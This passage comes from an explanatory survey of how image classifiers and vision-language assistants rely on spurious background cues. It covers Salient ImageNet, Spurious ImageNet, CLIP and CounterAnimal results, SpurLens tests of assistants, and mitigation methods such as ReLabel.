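Crowd workers judged the top five entries for each of the 232 labels, 1,160 in all. They judged 160 spurious by majority vote, and 93 labels had at least one spurious entry. All five entries were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

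*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the survey to the other 768 labels and found 468 more spurious features, bringing the total to 630 features in 357 labels. About 12% of the features examined for these labels were spurious, compared with 14% in the first survey, so the first survey's unusual choice of labels made little difference to the rate. For 15 labels, all five features were spurious.

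The true number is probably higher. In the first survey, the entries ranked fourth and fifth were spurious more often than those ranked above them, so a longer list would probably have included more spurious ones. An entry can be spurious for one label and core for another. For example, one that seems to respond to mountains was spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", but core for the labels for mountains, valleys and volcanoes.

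### Adding noise to the cue

To find out whether ordinary networks use these features, Singla and Feizi added noise to them. For each feature they took the 65 training photographs in which it was strongest and made a mask $m$ from the highlighted region, with values near 1 inside the region and near 0 elsewhere. They then changed each pixel value $x$ to

$$x' = x + \sigma\,m\,z,$$

where $z$ is a random number from a bell curve and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. They used $\sigma = 0.25$, which is weak enough to leave the content of the photograph recognisable. A network that ignored the region should therefore give the same answer as before.

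Adding noise to the fingers in photographs of sticking plasters ("band aid") lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 41.54 percentage points, equivalent to 27 of the 65 photographs. Adding noise to the neighbouring keys in "space bar" photographs lowered it by 46.15 points. The network correctly labelled 95.4% of the unaltered photographs of "drake" (a male duck). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered that accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

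The researchers chose these examples because the effects were large. For 34 of the 93 labels with a spurious feature, noise on one such feature reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This test is fairly easy to meet because it compares the spurious feature where noise reduced accuracy most with the core feature where it reduced accuracy least. Averaged over all the labels, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on the spurious regions as from noise on the core regions.

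Singla and colleagues later pointed out problems with that average. The two figures came from different sets of photographs, and the masks for spurious features often covered part of the object. In the larger survey they enlarged the mask around the object and treated everything outside it as spurious. They measured accuracy twice on the same photographs, once with noise outside the object ($a_C$) and once with noise on it ($a_S$), and combined the results as

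$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{a_C + a_S}{2}.$$

Relative core sensitivity (RCS) is the gap between a network's accuracy with noise outside the object and its accuracy with noise on it, divided by the largest gap possible for a network with the same average accuracy. Without this division, a network that stays accurate under noise would appear to rely little on the object. If accuracy is 70% with noise outside the object and 50% with noise on it, the average is 60%, the largest possible gap is 80 points, and the RCS is 20/80, or 0.25.

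Across 42 networks, the average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, so the transformers relied relatively more on the surroundings. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was a poor predictor of this reliance. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 were within 0.4 points of each other on those photographs but 9.2 points apart when noise was added outside the object.

A low RCS does not always indicate a fault. Singla and colleagues note that a flame can be so bright that it hides the matchstick, which makes the flame a good reason to answer "matchstick". The noise tests also use only photographs that contain the labelled object, so they can show that a network misses plasters when the fingers are unclear, but not whether it would label a bare hand "band aid". Neuhaus and colleagues raised this objection and designed their survey to find cues that trigger a label when the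 object is absent.

### Splitting a logit into components

Neuhaus and colleagues also used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but looked at combinations of entries. For label $k$, entry $j$ contributes $\psi_{kj}(x) = w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)$ to the logit of a photograph $x$. They calculated these 2,048 contributions for every training photograph with that label and subtracted each entry's average contribution, $\bar\psi_{kj}$. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of contributions that vary most across the photographs.

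Each pattern $l$ is a list of 2,048 numbers, $v_{lj}$. Its contribution to the logit is

$$\alpha_l(x) = \Bigl(\sum_j v_{lj}\Bigr)\sum_j v_{lj}\,\bigl(\psi_{kj}(x) - \bar\psi_{kj}\bigr).$$

The second sum measures how strongly the pattern is present in the photograph, and the first converts that amount into a change in the logit. Adding up all the patterns gives back the original logit:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \sum_j \bar\psi_{kj} + b_k.$$

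The last two terms are the same for every photograph, so $\alpha_l(x)$ is how far pattern $l$ moves the logit above or below its average for the label. This method is called neural PCA.

In the ten photographs of empty feeders, the feeder component raised the "hummingbird" logit by 2.9 to 5.9. With the other logits fixed, a rise of 2.9 multiplies the odds of the label by about 18, and a rise of 5.9 by about 365. In two of five randomly drawn photographs of hummingbirds, the same component lowered the logit by about 1, but the network still gave the label at least 96% confidence, so it could recognise a hummingbird without a feeder.

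For each label, the researchers generated a picture for each of the 128 components that varied most, starting from a plain grey image as they had for the feeder. They kept the ten components whose pictures got the highest confidence for the label. For each of these, a machine learning researcher looked at the generated picture, the five training photographs in which the component was strongest, and heatmaps of the regions responsible. The component was marked as spurious only if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the labelled object, all five photographs showed that thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object.

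This took about 45 seconds per label, or 13 hours for all 1,000, and produced 337 candidate spurious features. A second person checked them and removed any the two people disagreed on, which left 322 features in 230 labels.

### Why the two surveys disagree

The counts differ partly because the surveys used different criteria. Singla and Feizi counted any feature that was not part of the object, if it received at least three of five votes. Neuhaus and colleagues counted only features that could trigger the label on their own, and both of their judges had to agree.

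However, the stricter survey also found cues that the earlier one had missed. Neuhaus and colleagues later chose 100 of their labels for a collection of photographs, and the earlier survey reports no spurious feature for 46 of them, including "hummingbird", "koala", "freight car" and "neck brace". Together, the two surveys therefore found spurious features for at least 403 of the 1,000 labels.

A ranking by average contribution can miss a cue that appears in only some of a label's photographs. In an invented example, a feeder adds 6 to the logit in 15% of the hummingbird photographs and nothing in the rest, while a patch of green feathers adds 1 in all of them. The feeder's average contribution is 0.9, so it ranks below the feathers. But its contribution varies much more between photographs, and neural PCA detects that variation.

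The top entries for a label can also repeat each other. For "badger", three of the five had the same five strongest photographs. Principal components are less likely to repeat each other because each must be independent of the others. To check that the choice of network did not explain the difference, Neuhaus and colleagues applied neural PCA to the robust network that Singla and Feizi had used, and found the feeder there too.

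Even when both surveys flag a label, they may name different cues. For "band aid", Singla and Feizi give fingers as an example, while Neuhaus and colleagues list "labels", presumably printed labels on packaging. Both could be right, since a label can have several cues and neither survey tried to find them all.

### Photographs of the cue alone

The collection, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of the 100 labels. To find them, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted OpenImages by the strength of the spurious component and went through the top results. They kept a photograph only if it misled at least two of the four classifiers and two people judged that it showed the cue without the object.

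The listed cue for "neck brace" is "humans", so these photographs are the closest match to the invented jacket example. The cue descriptions are rough and don't show whether collars, chins or something else about the people prompted the label.

Going by the short descriptions, 34 of the 100 cues in the collection are people or parts of people. They include people in cars for "seat belt", people under water for "snorkel", people in suits for "mortarboard" and faces for "chain mail".

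A network's spurious score measures how well it separates these photographs from real examples. For label $k$, take a random ImageNet test photograph $x$ that has the label and a random photograph $s$ that shows only the cue. The score for the label is

$$\text{AUC}_k = P\bigl(p_k(x) > p_k(s)\bigr),$$

the chance that the network gives the real example the higher probability. The overall score is the average for the 100 labels. As with the AUC of the X-ray networks, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

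| Network | Training photographs | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet-1k | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 2 billion captioned web images, then ImageNet-1k | 88.2% | 0.912 |
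| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | – | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k only | – | 0.931 |

More accurate networks tend to score higher, but there are exceptions. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.851, while the deeper and slightly more accurate ResNet-101 scored 0.748.

Pretraining ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, on ImageNet-21k raised its score from 0.803 to 0.910. One likely reason is that ImageNet-21k has labels for some of the cues, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it has to distinguish a flag from a flagpole. Fine-tuning the network on ImageNet-1k, which lacks those extra labels, removes some of the benefit.

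Scores for individual labels vary widely around these averages. The robust network scored 0.246 for "band aid", so it gave the higher probability to the photograph without a plaster in about three out of four comparisons. It scored 0.279 for "flagpole", where the cue is American flags, and 0.332 for "bookshop", where the cue is shopfronts. Stronger networks do better on most labels, but some networks trained on ImageNet-21k still scored as low as 0.5 on labels such as "flagpole", "bakery" and "wing".

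A classifier can also score high and still mislabel many photographs, because the score depends only on the order of the probabilities. The cue for "quill", for example, is handwriting. ConvNeXt-L with ImageNet-21k training scored 0.93 for this label because it usually gave real quills a higher probability than handwriting alone. Yet "quill" was its top answer for more than 70% of the handwriting photographs, none of which showed a quill.

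The opposite can happen when the test photographs are poor examples of the label. One network scored 0.69 for "puck" and gave that label to all 75 photographs of ice hockey players without a puck. The puck is tiny or invisible in many of the test photographs, so they look much like the 75 without one. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned what a puck looks like.

### How the choice of photographs affects the scores

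Every photograph in Spurious ImageNet had already misled at least two classifiers, so the collection cannot show what share of all photographs of bird feeders would get the label "hummingbird". The scores are useful for comparing classifiers, but they would probably be higher on a random sample of photographs showing the same cues.

The selection of photographs may also affect the comparison. The photographs are ones that the four classifiers (the robust ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B) tended to get wrong. This puts those four at a disadvantage, and similar networks probably share some of their errors. ConvNeXt-L is a larger version of ConvNeXt-B, which may help explain why the ImageNet-1k version of ConvNeXt-L scored below the less accurate ViT-B. ViT-B, which is a transformer unlike the four, also gained less from ImageNet-21k, rising from 0.850 to 0.917.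 The gain from the larger collection therefore seems real, but the ConvNeXt-L result may overstate it.

In a small extra test, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, canals lined with buildings, and American flags, without using a network to choose them. The feeder photographs had no hummingbirds, the canal photographs no gondolas and the flag photographs no flagpoles, but the robust network gave those labels to six of the feeders, eight of the canals and seven of the flags. That is 21 errors in 30 photographs, so these cues can trigger a label even when no network is used to select the photographs. But the network is weak and the researchers already knew that it relied on these three cues, so the error rate would probably be much lower for a modern network and a typical label.

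### The share of all errors

Researchers have also started from a classifier's errors and sorted them by cause. For *When does dough become a bagel?*, five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a large vision transformer, made on about 20,000 ImageNet test photographs. They judged that 298 (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the classifier's answer was acceptable, the case was uncertain or the official label was faulty.

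That left 378 errors. In 64.0% of them, the model confused two similar labels, such as two breeds of dog. In another 14.3%, it gave the nearest label to something not on the list, such as "hamster" for a chinchilla. Spurious correlations accounted for 13.8%. In one such case, the model labeled a desk "desktop computer" when the photo showed a monitor and a mouse but no computer. The remaining 7.9% were unusual examples of an object.

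The 13.8% comes to 52 photographs, or roughly one in 400 of those tested, so such errors were rare for a strong model on ordinary test photographs. They made up a larger share of the worst errors. The reviewers collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models had made an obvious mistake, and attributed 15 of these, or 22%, to spurious correlations.

The figure of one in 400 is a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in use, because ordinary test sets seldom include photos that show a cue without its object. The reviewers also had to infer the cause from the photo and the wrong answer, and did not remove the suspected cue and run the model again.

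Reviewing errors by hand takes too long to repeat for hundreds of models. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023) wrote a program to classify the errors and ran it on 962 models. The program first counts an answer as correct if it matches another object in the photograph. It then tries the possible explanations from least to most serious, testing for spurious correlation last.

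The program uses a list of 1,019 pairs of labels that appear together in other ImageNet photographs. It counts an error as a spurious correlation if the wrong label forms one of these pairs with an object in the photograph. For example, one photograph shows a ski mask and mountains but no skis. A model that labels it "ski" has named an object that often appears with ski masks and mountains.

By this measure, spurious correlation explained up to 15% of the best models' errors on artifacts (man-made objects), and this share grew as models became more accurate. For living things, the share was far lower and stayed roughly constant. Most errors on living things, up to 88%, were confusions between similar species or breeds.

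The method probably explains part of this difference, because the program can detect a cue only if the cue has its own ImageNet label or appears with something that does. A desk often holds several objects that have labels, but a bird's surroundings are usually branches, snow or water, which have no labels. In Spurious ImageNet, 29 of the 100 labels are animals, and most of their cues are surroundings like these. Animals make up about two-fifths of ImageNet's labels, so they are still under-represented in Spurious ImageNet, but by much less than the program's results suggest.

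The program also agrees poorly with the human reviewers about which errors come from spurious correlations. The table compares their classifications of ViT-3B's 378 errors.

| Cause | Reviewers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion between similar labels | 242 | 224 |
| Similar object not on the list | 54 | 49 |
| Unusual example | 30 | 12 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 31 |
| No explanation found | 0 | 62 |

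The reviewers put 52 photographs under spurious correlations and the program put 31 there, but only seven are in both groups. Of the reviewers' other 45, the program found no explanation for 23 and gave 22 a milder one. The reviewers had put the program's other 24 under other causes. Peychev and colleagues looked at 85 photographs that the program and the reviewers had explained differently, and clearly preferred the reviewers' explanation for only 32, so some of the disagreement is about cases that have no obvious answer. The program may still give a roughly correct estimate for a whole group of errors, but it's unreliable for deciding whether a particular error came from an incidental cue.

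### Small objects and their surroundings

Many of the labels with the strongest cues are for small objects, such as pucks and space bars. To study objects with strong spurious cues, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) built Hard ImageNet, a collection of photographs with the outline of each object marked. They found that networks relied more on the surroundings when objects were small and away from the centre of the photograph.

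Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) tested this in another way in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. They used ViT-B/16, which divides a photograph into 196 squares and represents each one as a token. A transformer can run with a token missing, so the researchers could delete a square instead of painting over it. The colour used to paint over a square can itself mislead a network. When they masked parts of a photograph of a panda, for example, a ResNet-50 changed its answer to "soccer ball".

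They removed one token at a time and recorded how much the network's confidence in the correct label fell. If $\delta_i$ is the fall after removing token $i$, their main measure is

$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{i\,\in\,\text{outside}} \delta_i}{\max_{i\,\in\,\text{inside}} \delta_i},$$

where "inside" means inside the box that ImageNet's annotators drew around the object. A value above 1 means that the most influential square lies outside the box.

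The study compared three versions of the network: one trained on labelled photographs in the usual way, and two, DINO and MAE, trained first on photographs without labels. The table gives the average M-TSI for photographs that all three classified correctly and for those that at least one got wrong.

| Photographs | Usual training | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, any size of object | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
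| All correct, smallest objects | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| All correct, largest objects | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| At least one wrong, smallest objects | 1.63 | 1.47 | 1.38 |
| At least one wrong, largest objects | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The smallest objects cover at most 40 of the 196 squares, and the largest cover 121 to 160. Kang and colleagues left out photographs in which the box covered nearly the whole image. DINO relied least on the surroundings. All three versions have the same design, so the way a network is trained affects how much it relies on cues.

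In photographs that all three versions labelled correctly, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the highest averages for every version, between 2.6 and 5.0. Earlier surveys, using other methods, had also flagged all three labels. The researchers also found photographs in which the most influential squares lay over a watermark, like the copyright tags on the PASCAL VOC horse photographs.

The effect of size is less certain than it appears in the table. A small object leaves more squares outside the box, and the highest of 160 values will tend to be larger than the highest of 40 even if the network has no preference for the surroundings. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem in a second version of the measure, which uses averages instead of maximums. For correctly labelled photographs, it showed the opposite trend, rising from 0.37 for the smallest objects to 0.64 for the largest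 with the usual training. This may mean that a few squares outside a small object matter a great deal while most hardly matter, as one would expect with a compact cue such as a hand or a face.

The boxes also cause some errors. For some photographs of rapeseed, the box covers only a few plants, so the measure counts the other plants in the field as surroundings. And because the researchers measured confidence in the correct label, a high value for a mislabelled photograph doesn't show that the surroundings produced the wrong answer. They published these figures in April 2026, but the three versions of the network date from 2020 to 2022, so the results may not hold for newer classifiers.

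## Whether models trained on captions still do it

People post pictures of feeders, collars and hands on the web and describe them in their own words. A model trained on these captioned pictures can learn what ImageNet-1k's labels do not teach, such as that a feeder can appear without a hummingbird, so it might depend less on incidental cues. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Many assistants that answer questions about pictures use CLIP or a similar model as their vision component.

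### Labels written as text

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) $x$, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector $t$ of the same length. The similarity of the picture and the text is

$$y(x,t) = \frac{x \cdot t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert},$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and the bars stand for the length of a vector. Training takes a batch of pictures with their captions. It adjusts both networks to raise each picture's similarity to its own caption and lower its similarity to the others.

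To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer writes a short text for each candidate label, such as "A photo of a neck brace." CLIP assigns the label whose text is most similar to the photo. The developer can change the list of labels without retraining the model.

The similarities tend to lie close together, so the original CLIP models multiply them by 100 before applying softmax. Suppose the jacket photograph has a similarity of 0.24 to "neck brace" and 0.21 to "stethoscope" (invented figures). If these are the only labels, "neck brace" gets a probability of 95%. If the developer adds "jacket" and its similarity is 0.29, "jacket" gets over 99%.

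A developer who doesn't think to add "jacket" still has a closed label set. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) had CLIP choose between "spider" and "crab". For pictures of spiders on a beach, CLIP was right only about 42% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Captions also leave things out. "Dad's biggest tench" doesn't mention the hands holding the fish and, like an ImageNet label, doesn't indicate where the fish is in the picture. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested whether fuller captions would help. They fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, each shown against its own background colour 80% of the time. Some captions named only the object, and others also named the colour. When the colours changed, neither kind of caption had made CLIP noticeably more robust than ordinary training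 with labels did.

They also analysed a simplified form of CLIP's training mathematically. If a background nearly always accompanies an object and gives a sufficiently stronger signal than the object does, the model mislabels at least about half the pictures in which the background and object point to different labels. Like Hermann and colleagues' result, this applies better to large backgrounds than to a collar.

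### Animals on unusual backgrounds

A CLIP network fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k did fairly well on Spurious ImageNet, but Neuhaus and colleagues chose those photographs to expose the cues that ImageNet classifiers use. Models trained on captioned web pictures may learn different cues, so Wang and colleagues built a test called CounterAnimal around CLIP's own errors.

Researchers downloaded 300 to 800 photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife observations. They removed unclear ones, including those where the animal was small, and sorted the rest by background. They then ran one CLIP model on them, with the 1,000 ImageNet names as labels. If its accuracy for an animal differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds, they kept the photographs with the highest-accuracy background as the "easy" group and those with the lowest as the "hard" group. This left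 45 animals and 13,100 photographs. The model's accuracy on polar bears was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass. On vultures it was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

| Network | Training pictures | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the photographs) | LAION-400M | 67% | 37% | 30 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73% | 53% | 20 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82% | 66% | 16 |
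| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89% | 80% | 9 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85% | 75% | 10 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89% | 81% | 8 |

LAION and DataComp are collections of captioned web pictures, and DataComp was filtered more strictly. For ViT-B/16, increasing the LAION training set from 400 million to 2 billion pictures reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points, while training on the smaller DataComp collection reduced it to 16.1. Larger networks also tended to have smaller drops.

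Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet classifiers are more robust than CLIP to these cues. Their test favours that result, because they chose backgrounds on which a CLIP model did poorly, and the ImageNet classifiers had trained directly on these 45 labels. Even so, the best CLIP models did about as well as the best ImageNet ones. The test is better evidence that models trained on captions still rely on incidental cues than that caption training makes the problem worse.

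### How much of the drop comes from the background

An animal's pose often changes with the background, so errors that seem to come from the background may come from the pose. Flamingos photographed against the sky are usually flying, for example, and vultures in trees are perching. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) raise this objection in *Concept Regions Matter* and try to measure how many errors the background causes. They group similar squares of a picture into clusters, hide one cluster at a time from CLIP and record how far the picture's similarity to the predicted label falls. They count an error as background-driven if the influential clusters lie mainly outside the object's outline.

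A CLIP ViT-B/16 mislabelled 32.1% of the photographs in the easy group and 46.6% of those in the hard group. Of these errors, 6.2% in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group were background-driven, so background-driven errors rose only from about 2.0% of the easy photographs to about 3.4% of the hard ones. Confusion between similar animals was much more common, at 60.4% of errors.

These figures probably understate the effect of the background, because the method identifies regions that support the wrong label. When a polar bear stands on grass, the right label loses the support that snow would have given it. The model may then choose another bear species because of the animal's shape, and the method would not show that the missing snow contributed to the error.

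In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 33 labels and used an image-editing model to put every object on 20 different backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, but the clustering method attributed only 15.6% of the errors to the background. The loss ranged from almost nothing for a few labels to more than 50 points for others. Some of it may come from the editing, which can also distort the object.

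Making the objects smaller raised the background-driven share of errors to 33.9% for this model, and also raised it for the other 17 CLIP-type models tested. This agrees with the finding from Hard ImageNet that networks rely more on the surroundings when the object is small.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used masks to separate the animals in CounterAnimal from their backgrounds. The gap between easy and hard photographs stayed at about 10 points for one strong CLIP model and 6 points for another. Pose or some other difference between the animals probably explains most of the gap for both models.

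Some individual errors seem to come from the background. The supplement to the later version of *Concept Regions Matter* (2026) reports that CLIP was right only about 30% of the time on photographs of cars in water. The regions that influenced its answer were on the car when it answered "car" and on the water and sky when it answered "ship".

### Words in the picture

Writing in a photograph can act as a cue for CLIP even when the named object is absent. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, found this while searching several CLIP models for unexpected evidence. They used a network called a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each picture's vector as a sum of a few components, chosen from 30,000. For every ImageNet label, they measured how much each component usually contributed to the similarity in training photographs with that label. They then looked at pictures from outside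 the label that CLIP nevertheless matched to it strongly. If a component contributes $R$ to such a match, and its usual contribution has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$z = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

shows how unusual the contribution is. A value above 3 marks it as suspicious.

Manual inspection of the suspicious components revealed more than 220 failure cases. Some involved visual cues like those in Spurious ImageNet. Others involved written words or ambiguous labels, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. CLIP probably learned to match written words because captions often repeat the text on a shop sign or product.

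The researchers classified the same CLIP image vectors in two ways, by matching them to text labels and by training linear classifiers on labelled examples. Matching to text labels resisted incidental visual cues better, but did clearly worse when the picture contained misleading words or the label was ambiguous. Because both methods used the same image vectors, the difference must come from how each one represents the labels. Longer texts, such as "an image of" followed by the label, reduced the effect of misleading words.

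A developer who trains a classifier on CLIP's vectors can lose some of the protection that text labels give. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports a similar loss in a classifier trained on 16 examples per label, which matched the accuracy of the text labels on ImageNet but was less robust on other collections.

Dreyer and colleagues found a medical example in a version of CLIP for skin photographs. They trained a linear classifier on the model's vectors to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and it learned to treat a red tint as evidence against the disease. Adding red to the pictures lowered the classifier's accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%.

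### Assistants that can answer "no"

An assistant that discusses pictures usually joins a vision network to a language model, which writes the answer. A user can ask whether a photograph shows a neck brace, and the assistant can answer no instead of having to choose from a list of wrong labels. If it still answers yes because of a collar, the error cannot be due to a fixed list of labels.

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested how often assistants say an absent object is present when the photo shows something that often appears with it. For each object, GPT-4 proposed up to 32 such items. A separate object detector then ranked photos without the object by how clearly each item was visible. The researchers took the 50 or 100 photos at each end of the ranking and asked each assistant, in three different wordings, whether the object was there. For each object and assistant,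 they reported the item that made the largest difference.

For LLaVA, one of the assistants, the strongest incidental cue for "bird" was a feeder. The table shows how often each assistant reported an absent object, averaged over the 100 labels of Spurious ImageNet and 77 everyday objects from COCO, a collection of crowded scenes.

| Assistant | ImageNet, companion present | ImageNet, companion absent | COCO, companion present | COCO, companion absent |
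|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 12.1% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 18.8% | 1.9% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 9.0% | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 18.4% | 1.0% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% | 0.2% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The assistants correctly answered "no" in most cases, but a false "yes" was several times as likely when a companion was present. Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, so the error persists in fairly recent models, though the version tested is small.

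Choosing the strongest of many companions makes the differences larger than those for a typical companion. The ImageNet figures may also be too high because some photographs counted as lacking an object may contain it. These photographs were random ones with a different official label, and many ImageNet photographs show several listed objects. Those with the usual companion are the most likely to contain the object too, in which case "yes" would be correct. The COCO figures should be more reliable because COCO lists the objects in each scene, and the researchers dropped three categories that its annotators had often missed.

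The assistants also missed objects more often when their companions were absent. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects with the strongest companion present and 67.6% without it. For Qwen3.5, the figures were 96.9% and 86.4%.

To see whether the language model was responsible, Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features from a vision network alone. These classifiers recognised objects about 6 points less often without the companion, a drop similar to Qwen2-VL's on the same collection. The researchers conclude that the vision network already has the bias. But the classifiers learned from photographs in which the companions were common, and Dreyer and colleagues' results suggest that such training can itself make a model rely more on a cue.

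### Counting from memory

An assistant can also give the usual answer about a familiar object even when the picture shows something different. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made small changes to well-known subjects, such as adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo, and asked five leading assistants to count the changed feature. The assistants, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. Their accuracy averaged 17.05% over seven kinds of altered or unusual picture, and was 2.12% on animals with an extra leg. About 76% of all answers were the typical ones, such as two legs for a chicken.

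In these seven tests, the misleading evidence is mostly the subject itself, not something beside it. One test comes closer to using an incidental cue. It showed grids of dots or tally marks in which the number in every cell but one followed a pattern. When asked about the exception, the assistants answered correctly 22.4% of the time and gave the number suggested by the surrounding cells 43.5% of the time. The researchers had invented the grids, so the assistants couldn't have gotten that number from general knowledge.

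Removing the backgrounds raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut typical answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. Typical answers fell by almost twice as much as accuracy rose, so many of the changed answers were still wrong. The background clearly contributed to the errors, but in some of the abstract pictures removing it meant redrawing much of the subject, which could also make the subject less recognisable.

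A simple classifier trained on the output of the assistants' vision networks could identify the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. Vo and colleagues take this as a sign that the vision network encodes the extra leg and the language model then overrides it. Hosseini and colleagues instead trace part of the problem to the vision network. They can both be right, since a vision network can encode the number of legs accurately and still associate a feeder with a bird.

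### Easy questions in late 2026

Assistants have improved a great deal since these tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reported results for 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

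Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The 73% includes all perception errors, such as miscounting and misreading. A model might miss a steamless mug because hot drinks usually steam or because it miscounted, and the exam doesn't separate the two. The questions are also harder for models than easy questions in general, because the researchers built them from questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries.

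The five best models succeeded at least once in four tries on every group of related questions. A cue that always produced the same wrong answer would make a model fail all four tries on a group, and none of the five did. A weaker cue could still cause some of the occasional errors. To find out, researchers would need to run a test like Hosseini and colleagues' on the strongest current models, with and without the companion object.

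## What reduces reliance on incidental cues

Developers can try to reduce a classifier's reliance on an incidental cue by changing the training photographs, the list of labels, the training procedure or the trained network. Most of these methods need someone to identify the cue first. Most tests of the methods use photographs that contain an object on the label list, so they measure whether the classifier recognises the object without its usual cue. Few tests measure whether the classifier stops naming the object when only the cue is present, which is the error in the jacket example.

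### Better labels for the training photographs

ReLabel, a method by Yun and colleagues, gives each training crop its own labels instead of the whole photograph's label. A strong classifier, trained on a much larger collection, first scores the ImageNet labels at each cell of a 15 by 15 grid over the photograph. For each crop, the training program averages the scores over the part of the grid inside it and applies softmax. A crop from a photograph labelled "ox" might then count partly as "barn" and partly as "fence".

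The method does not require anyone to know the cues beforehand, and it takes little computation. Scoring all the training photographs took about 10 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 328 hours to train a ResNet-50. The network's ordinary accuracy rose by 1.4 points, and its accuracy on pictures with deliberately misleading backgrounds rose from 25.9% to 34.6%.

However, the new labels can only be as good as the classifier that produces them. When Yun and colleagues used a weaker classifier to produce them, the ResNet-50 reached 76.1% on ImageNet, compared with 77.5% with the original labels. The strong classifier had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet's single labels, so it may itself score a coat as "stethoscope".

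A developer who knows the cue can give it its own label. Going by Neuhaus and colleagues' figures, all of the roughly 390 feeder photographs in ImageNet-1k have the label "hummingbird". If a developer added 1,300 photographs of empty feeders under the label "bird feeder", only 390 of 1,690 feeder photographs, or 23%, would have the label "hummingbird". The network would then have to detect the bird to tell the two labels apart.

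The closest real test is training on ImageNet-21k, which has labels for feeders and flags. This training raised ViT-B's spurious score, but some of that gain may come from the additional photographs, and the networks still had trouble telling flags from flagpoles.

### An "unknown" label or a first check

An "unknown" label can't cover every possible object outside the list. Warden points out that the developer also has to decide how many pictures of each kind to include and what share of the training set they should make up, and that unknown objects resembling known ones are especially difficult to handle. If the "unknown" photographs include a dog breed that looks nearly identical to a listed breed, the classifier will probably start to reject dogs it used to label correctly.

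For the plant disease app, Warden suggests first running a separate classifier that only distinguishes leaves from a random selection of other photographs. If it finds no plant, the app shows an error message and does not run the disease classifier. The app can also show instructions to point the camera at a leaf. Warden gives no measurements for either idea.

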